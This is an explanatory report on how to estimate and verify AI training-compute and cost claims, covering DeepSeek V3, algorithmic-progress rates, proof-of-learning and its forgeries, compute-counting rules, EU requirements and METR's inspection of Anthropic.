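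The general point about scale is better supported than any of these totals. Ho and colleagues had raised it as a possibility, and earlier work on speech models had also found that Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and gives an extreme version of it:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A stands for the quality of the methods and T for training compute. Better methods help only while A is smaller than T. If compute stops growing, progress stops once A reaches T.

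### Newer estimates

More recent studies have not settled on a single rate.

| Study | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction error, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on many benchmarks | about 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction error, extrapolated from small models | about 2.1 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | about 10 |
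| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Ten easy benchmarks, models up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, which allowed comparisons between models never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 50 for the paper's main estimate of algorithmic progress across different families of models, and has updated the 2024 study's interval to between 1.5 and 64.

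Epoch AI's own guess for the yearly gain in efficiency has an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. Anson Ho supports it partly with a comparison that needs little statistics. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, which suggests a 2- to 5-fold gain a year. But he also noticed that a 10-fold gain a year would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs are too similar for that to be plausible. Ho thinks that better training text and gains that grow with scale explain much of the difference in efficiency, though he isn't sure that the numbers add up.

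Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of training text directly by training small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The newest recipe with the newest text improved on the oldest pair by about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Here too the separate gains don't multiply, since their product would be about 44-fold.

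These results may not carry over to models like V3, which took about 330,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han expect carefully selecting text to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also suggest that many design improvements are valuable mainly because they make large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't show.

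The rates in the table differ partly because they measure different things. Prediction error on fixed texts misses most of what post-training adds. Benchmark scores include those gains, but they also rise when developers train models for the tests. None of the rates is a neutral standard for judging a new announcement.

### From one model to a trend

V3's technical report gives one useful data point, the model's performance at a stated amount of compute. A gain calculated from that point holds only at the scale of the comparison. Comparing V3 with the largest Llama gives a gain over Meta's dense design of a factor of roughly 8 to 11 at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A university group with a ten-thousandth of that compute might get a much smaller gain from copying V3.

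Some evidence suggests that the gain from mixtures of experts, the main source of V3's saving, depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found much larger gains than the factor of 2 used by Gundlach and colleagues. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both papers found that the gain grows with compute. If so, DeepSeek could have achieved much of its saving over Llama by using a known design at a large scale, without any sudden advance in methods.

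The timing fits that explanation. Even at 50-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, five months of progress would bring only about a fivefold gain. V3's advantage over Llama was larger, so either the field advanced faster than that in those months or Meta's design was already behind what was possible. Mixtures of experts were in use before Meta trained Llama, which favours the second possibility.

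A ratio of costs says even less about methods than a ratio of compute. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, examined nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a factor of about 600. Byrnes, who describes himself as no expert on training such models, suggested this breakdown:

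6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (software better suited to the chips) × 8 (better training text) = 600

The individual factors are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, a 600-fold fall in cost reflects only about a fivefold improvement in learning methods. For V3 and the largest Llama, prices and chip speed cancel out, because both developers used chips of equal speed about equally well. The ratio still reflects differences in training text, chatbot answers in that text, and the models' unequal abilities. When someone compares V3 with a closed model whose cost is known only from a remark, none of these factors cancel out.

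Announcements are also poor evidence of when developers discovered a method. V3's compressed form of attention was widely noticed in January 2025, but Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had published it with V2 in June 2024. Closed companies may use a method for years before anyone else describes it, and Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that this happened with 8-bit training. In such cases, dating progress by publication puts the improvement too late, and makes it look sudden if one open developer reveals several of these methods at once.

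A commenter on Byrnes's article gave an example of how publication dates can mislead. DeepMind's closed model Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth as much compute as two families of open models from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Someone who knew only the dates, scores and compute would conclude that methods had got worse. Byrnes thought Gopher's training text, which included far more books, might explain the difference, but he also considered unpublished methods a possibility.

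Selection distorts the trend further. In the earlier example of ten equally good developers, luck alone made the cheapest run cost about 31 percent less than the mean. With a hundred such developers, it would cost about 50 percent less. The record-low cost would therefore fall by more than a quarter just because more companies had entered the field.

### The progress that V3 does establish

V3 is still much better evidence than most announcements, because outsiders can test the model and check whether the stated compute is plausible. By 26 December 2024 at the latest, a developer could reach V3's performance with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. This is true regardless of who invented the methods or when, and even if the run was unusually lucky or well selected.

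The compute used to train V3 is an upper limit on the compute needed for its performance, and so sets a lower limit on progress relative to any earlier method whose compute is known. The safest comparisons are with models that used more compute than V3 but performed worse, because they don't require converting test scores into FLOP. Comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B put the lower limit at about twofold, counting better training text as part of the method. The higher figure for the largest Llama depends on a rough conversion between prediction error and compute.

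Even the twofold limit relies on DeepSeek's count of training tokens. If V3 had trained on twice as many tokens as reported, it would have used slightly more compute than Llama 3.1 70B. The guaranteed gain over that model would disappear, and the gain over the largest Llama would fall to a factor of 4 to 6.

V3 doesn't put an upper limit on algorithmic progress, because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may already have been able to reach the same performance with less compute, as Epoch AI suspected. V3 doesn't establish a yearly rate either, because its technical report gives the date of the finished model but not when the saving began to accumulate. A tenfold saving implies progress of about 250-fold a year if it built up over the five months between Llama and V3, but 2.2-fold a year if the methods behind it accumulated over three years. The lower rate is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate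 for the decade before.

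## What evidence would let an outsider verify a new claim?

An outsider can check most of the arithmetic behind V3's training run, but has to trust DeepSeek about the number of training tokens and whether any earlier attempts failed. A developer could make its next claim easier to verify by publishing more or by letting someone inspect its records, though neither would settle every question.

| Evidence | What an outsider can establish | What the outsider must still take on trust |
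|---|---|---|
| A stated total | Little, beyond whether the number is physically possible | Almost everything, including what the total covers |
| An itemised report | Which stages the total covers, and whether hours, chips and arithmetic fit together | The hours and the number of tokens |
| Downloadable parameters | Arithmetic per token, and performance | The number of tokens, the hours and the source of the text |
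| Open data, code and training logs | The number of tokens, and how the model improved during the run | That no unlogged runs took place |
| Independent retraining | That the method reaches the stated performance with the stated compute | What the original developer spent |
| Audited accounts | What the whole company spent on compute and staff | How much of it went into one model |
| Inspection with inside access | Potentially all of the above, including failed runs | The inspector's judgement, and whatever the company withheld |

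DeepSeek supplied the first three for V3. The listing documents for MiniMax and Z.ai gave audited totals, but not the cost of any single model.

A developer can also state what it expects from a training run before starting it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists things a company could tell the public or trusted partners before a large run, including the start and end dates, the expected compute in FLOP and the expected capability. The list is meant to help governments prepare for risks, but it would also help outsiders check cost claims. If ten developers had registered their expected compute and one then announced a record, the public could see that it had simply been the luckiest of the ten.

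### Fully open models

Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, from March 2025, comes with its training text, code, logs and many intermediate checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during the run). Ai2 says the model performs about as well as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B for roughly a third of the training cost. Both models have about 32 billion parameters. Ai2 used about 6 trillion tokens and Alibaba reports 18 trillion, so the rule of six also gives OLMo 2 about a third of the compute.

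Outsiders can check how many tokens Ai2 used, but not how many Alibaba used to train Qwen. If Alibaba had used 12 trillion, the saving would be twofold. Even when a developer publishes everything it has, outsiders can therefore check only part of its claim if the baseline is another developer's model.

Marin, an open project led from Stanford, also makes its research process public. Its members post descriptions of experiments before running them and leave the failures up, so an outsider can estimate the research compute as well as the cost of the final run. Only a public record of this kind would have shown what V3 cost to develop.

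Open data and code also let another team retrain the model. If the second team succeeds, the method works at the stated compute, even if the first developer misreported its costs. A failure is harder to interpret, because the second team may have made a mistake.

### Records kept by someone else

Logs come from the developer, which has an interest in what they show, but companies that rent out chips keep their own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these compute providers keep records for governments, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, which Heim and colleagues think is probably enough to tell large-scale training from other work and to measure the compute it took.

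A computing provider's records would include failed runs but would not show what text the customer trained on, because the provider would need the customer's code and data to determine that. Such records would not have helped with V3, since DeepSeek very probably used its own cluster. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover companies that supply their own computing power, but a company's records of its own computing are not independent evidence.

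Still, compute is easier to verify than most other things about an AI model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for checking what developers do, partly because methods for understanding a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to prove anything to another party.

### Can a developer prove how it trained a model?

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a technical answer in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to let a developer show that it had trained a model itself instead of stealing it. During training, the developer records:

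- the starting parameters, and a checkpoint after every so many steps
- which examples it used in each step, with a digital fingerprint of the data that changes if anyone alters it
- the settings, such as the learning rate.

The verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints. For each, it loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps on the same examples, and measures how far its result is from the ending checkpoint. It has to allow a small difference because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next.

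This procedure was designed mainly to let a model's owner prove that it did at least a certain amount of work. A developer claiming cheap training has to prove that it did no more work than it says. A complete and genuine record can show that too. If the recorded steps lead from random starting parameters to the released model, they were enough to produce it, and the training compute is the total arithmetic in those steps.

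Checking seems affordable. Suppose DeepSeek had divided V3's pre-training into 1,000 intervals. Each would have taken 2,664 GPU-hours, or about $5,300 at $2 an hour. If DeepSeek had hidden extra training in a tenth of the intervals, a verifier who repeated 20 intervals at random would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of those, at a cost of about $107,000. If DeepSeek had hidden all the extra training in a single interval, the parameters would have changed unusually far there, which is one reason the method includes checking the largest changes. Storing the checkpoints would be a bigger problem. Each checkpoint of V3 would take 5.4 terabytes at 8 bytes per parameter, which is enough for the parameters and the optimizer's running averages, and a thousand would take 5.4 petabytes.

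However, someone can forge the record. Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) that an attacker who has only the finished model can invent a series of checkpoints leading up to it, then make tiny changes to the training examples until each invented step passes the check. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had helped to invent the method, found more reliable forgeries that took less computation. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training works. A developer could use such a forgery to make an expensive training run look short and cheap.

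*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to make forgery harder. The developer commits in advance to a random seed, a number from which the computer derives the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so the developer can't choose a convenient order afterwards. The paper adds a test based on the fact that language models briefly predict text they have just trained on better than similar text they haven't seen. The verifier takes the text that the developer says it used between two checkpoints and measures how well each checkpoint predicts it. If the later checkpoint shows no special improvement on that text, the record is suspect.

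This test takes little compute because it needs only predictions, which use two of the six FLOP per parameter that training spends on each token. Testing 1 percent of V3's tokens on two checkpoints each would take about 0.7 percent of the pre-training compute and cost roughly $36,000. In experiments with a small GPT-2 model and with public models of up to about a billion parameters, the combined checks caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

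The prediction test catches a developer that lists text it never used, but a developer that wants to look frugal would be tempted to leave out text it did use. A verifier can't test text it doesn't know about, so it has to repeat the training steps to detect the omission. It also needs the training text and code, which companies guard most closely, so in practice the verifier would have to be a trusted third party or work inside a secured facility. Even a perfect record of one run omits earlier abandoned runs and the compute used for a teacher model whose answers appear in the training text.

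### What should the total include?

Even when a number is proven, its usefulness depends on the rules for calculating it. Casper and colleagues propose seven such rules for governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* covers some of the same issues for the industry.

| Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|
| Count all the cost and compute the developer spends on the way to the final system | Count the operations that trained the finished model; exclude discarded versions and repeated calculations |
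| Exclude what others spent on free, openly available resources | No rule |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | No rule |
| Allow reasonable estimates, with reasons | Allow approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent |
| Require an itemised report that others can audit | No such report; the method of calculation can depend on context |
| Set separate legal thresholds for cost and for compute | Discusses compute only |
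| Update thresholds and standards regularly | No schedule, though compute should serve only until better measures exist |

Casper and colleagues want each item in the report to describe an activity, explain any estimate or exemption, and show the calculation. Developers would count compute for data preparation and testing as well as training, but not salaries or chip purchases. V3's reported cost under these rules would therefore have been more than $5.576 million but much less than DeepSeek's full spending. They admit that it is unclear how to count basic research, since a company may use one discovery in many models.

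Their rule about open resources needs an exception for a developer's own recent releases. Without one, DeepSeek could have treated V3, which it had released less than a month before R1, as a free resource and reported $294,000 as the whole cost of R1. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should still count anything they themselves released in, for example, the six months before a project began.

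The Forum's rules are closer to what DeepSeek did, and they suit a comparison of finished models. But the Forum also accepts two ways of calculating compute, which can give very different answers. One uses the model's design, as the rule of six does. The other multiplies the chip time by the chip's peak speed, with no allowance for utilisation. For V3's pre-training, the first method gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second, using 2.664 million GPU-hours at the SXM module's 8-bit peak, gives 1.9 × 10²⁵, nearly six times as much. The Forum calls the first method more precise and suggests the second for initial assessments. A developer that used the second for a rival and the first for itself could report a nearly sixfold saving even if both models used the same compute.

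### The European rules

Those two answers fall on either side of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the choice of method can have legal consequences in the European Union. Under the Act, the total includes computation from all activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This is broader than the Forum's approach. A developer that generates training examples with its own model has to count at least the computation used to generate them.

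Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* explains why this breadth matters. When legislators drafted the Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning, which can use a lot of compute that regulations often don't count.

The European Commission's final guidelines, published in July 2025, let developers calculate compute from either the hardware or the model's design, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. That tolerance is reasonable for a law that sorts models into broad classes, but it is too loose for efficiency claims. If two models' totals could each be wrong by 30 percent, a reported tenfold saving could be anywhere from 5.4-fold to 18.6-fold, and a reported 1.4-fold saving could be no saving at all. Small choices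 can matter even for the law, since the estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training is only 3 percent below the legal threshold before post-training is included.

Most of the information that European law requires from developers isn't made public. Developers must record the training compute, training time and energy used, and give these records to the Commission's AI Office when it asks. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must also notify the Commission within two weeks. The public gets a summary of the training content and a list of the models that the Commission places in the highest class, but has no right to see the compute figures. Developers of openly licensed models below the threshold don't have to keep the records, so the law requires least from the developers most likely to announce a cheap open model.

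### Inside access at Anthropic

The most thorough outside inspection of an AI developer so far took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Inspectors from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models, wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in the research. Their findings don't show what any one model cost to train, but the inspection is the best available example of what inspectors can learn inside a company and how much of it they can pass on.

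METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of data, which includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not get to try the unreleased models and did not ask to.

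The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. To put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR dated them by the day most of Anthropic's employees could use them.

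That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, by Mowshowitz's account. Most of the team settled on "around twice" the earlier pace for well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, but said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

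METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite these limits, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The benchmark evidence alone is compatible with a small acceleration, so the finding depends heavily on the other evidence METR saw.

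In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its inspectors found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the missing items, and these would have been the most useful numbers for judging efficiency claims. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

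The terms of access also let Anthropic turn down METR's requests, and partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and improving capabilities. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

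Inside access exposed one gap between what Anthropic believed and what it published. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, and Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 for one important indicator from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied the main assessment. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The public wording was literally true, but no outsider could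 have discovered from published numbers how close the estimate was to 2.

### Google DeepMind's own account

Google DeepMind reported on the same question in *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) and found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and more organisational investment.

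The two findings can both be true, since they concern different companies and use different indexes. METR drew its own conclusions from Anthropic's data, while Google assessed itself and chose its own explanation for the one result that stood out. That explanation is plausible, but an outsider would need to compare the model's training compute with that of its predecessors to test it. In November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His remark doesn't refute the October finding, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple "no".

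Neither report is a statement about cheaper training. An invented example shows what it would take to convert a faster rise in capability into a gain in efficiency. Suppose a capability score rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute or equivalent improvement in methods. If a company's compute grows 4-fold a year and its methods improve 3-fold, together they equal a 12-fold increase in compute. Doubling the pace at which the score rises would require a 144-fold increase (12 × 12) each year. If compute still grows only 4-fold, methods must improve 36-fold a year instead of 3-fold. So a doubled pace could imply a very large gain in efficiency, or a much smaller one if the score doesn't follow this rule. Readers can't tell which without the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed, and even those would not give the GPU-hours of any particular model.

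### Checking a tenfold saving

Suppose a developer announces a mixture-of-experts model that matches the developer's previous model with a tenth of the training compute. The new model has 20 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens in 1 million H100 GPU-hours. The previous model was dense, with 100 billion parameters, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Anyone can download both. Each row of this table applies one more check, using the result of the row before.

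| Question | Finding in this example | Remaining saving |
|---|---|---|
| Do the stated figures give the ratio? | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Could the chips have done the work in the stated time? | Yes, at 333 trillion FLOP per second, 34 percent of the 16-bit peak | 10 |
| Are the models equally good on tests that the developer did not choose? | Not quite; the new one would need about 20 percent more compute | 8.3 |
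| Was there already a more efficient model? | Yes, a rival's public model did as well as the old one with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 |
| Did the developer train a teacher for this model? | Yes, with another 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 |

The literal claim is almost correct, since the developer came close to its old model's performance with about a tenth of the compute in the final run. But the saving from better methods is a factor of 1.2, which is within the error of the estimates. The last row is debatable. If the teacher also serves customers or helps to train other models, only part of its compute should be counted here, and the rival may have had a teacher too.

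The number of tokens is still unverified. If the developer had used 20 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, the chips would have averaged 667 trillion FLOP per second. That is 67 percent of the 16-bit peak, which is hard to believe, but only 34 percent of the 8-bit peak. An outsider should therefore ask which number format the developer used, and then ask for logs and checkpoints.

To learn whether the new method caused the gain, someone has to train the old and new methods on the same text, tuning both with equal care. Doing this at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the new model's compute would take about 222,000 GPU-hours, or $444,000 at $2 an hour. Testing three sizes rather than one shows whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale. A developer could easily afford all three, but an academic group might manage only the two smaller sizes, for about $44,000.

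### How much secrecy is reasonable?

Most of the checks in this example need only a few details: the GPU-hours for each stage, the type of chip, the number format, the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens, the compute used for any teacher model, and a named baseline. A developer can publish all of these without revealing the training text or the code. DeepSeek published nearly all of them for V3, and Meta did the same for Llama.

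They do have some value to competitors, however. The number of active parameters in a closed model reveals a good deal about what it costs to serve, and therefore about the developer's profit margin. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports could burden developers and create security risks even when only regulators receive them. The redactions at Anthropic raise a more serious version of this concern. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He is probably right about that, since developers copy one another's methods quickly. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast has a further reason to want such details kept private.

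A confidential audit can protect the details and still give the public an answer if the developer and auditor agree beforehand on what the auditor will publish. For a cost claim, that could be the total FLOP, the stages it covers, the compute used for teacher models and abandoned runs, and which records the auditor checked. METR had the valuable right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But Anthropic decided what to remove after METR had done the work, so readers got the conclusion without most of the support for it.

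The case for secrecy is also weaker when a developer uses a low training cost to attract customers or investors, because it has already chosen to publicize part of its accounts. Developers that never mention their training costs may have good reasons to keep them private. But if a developer advertises a figure and won't say which stages it covers or what it compared the model with, readers lose little by ignoring the number.
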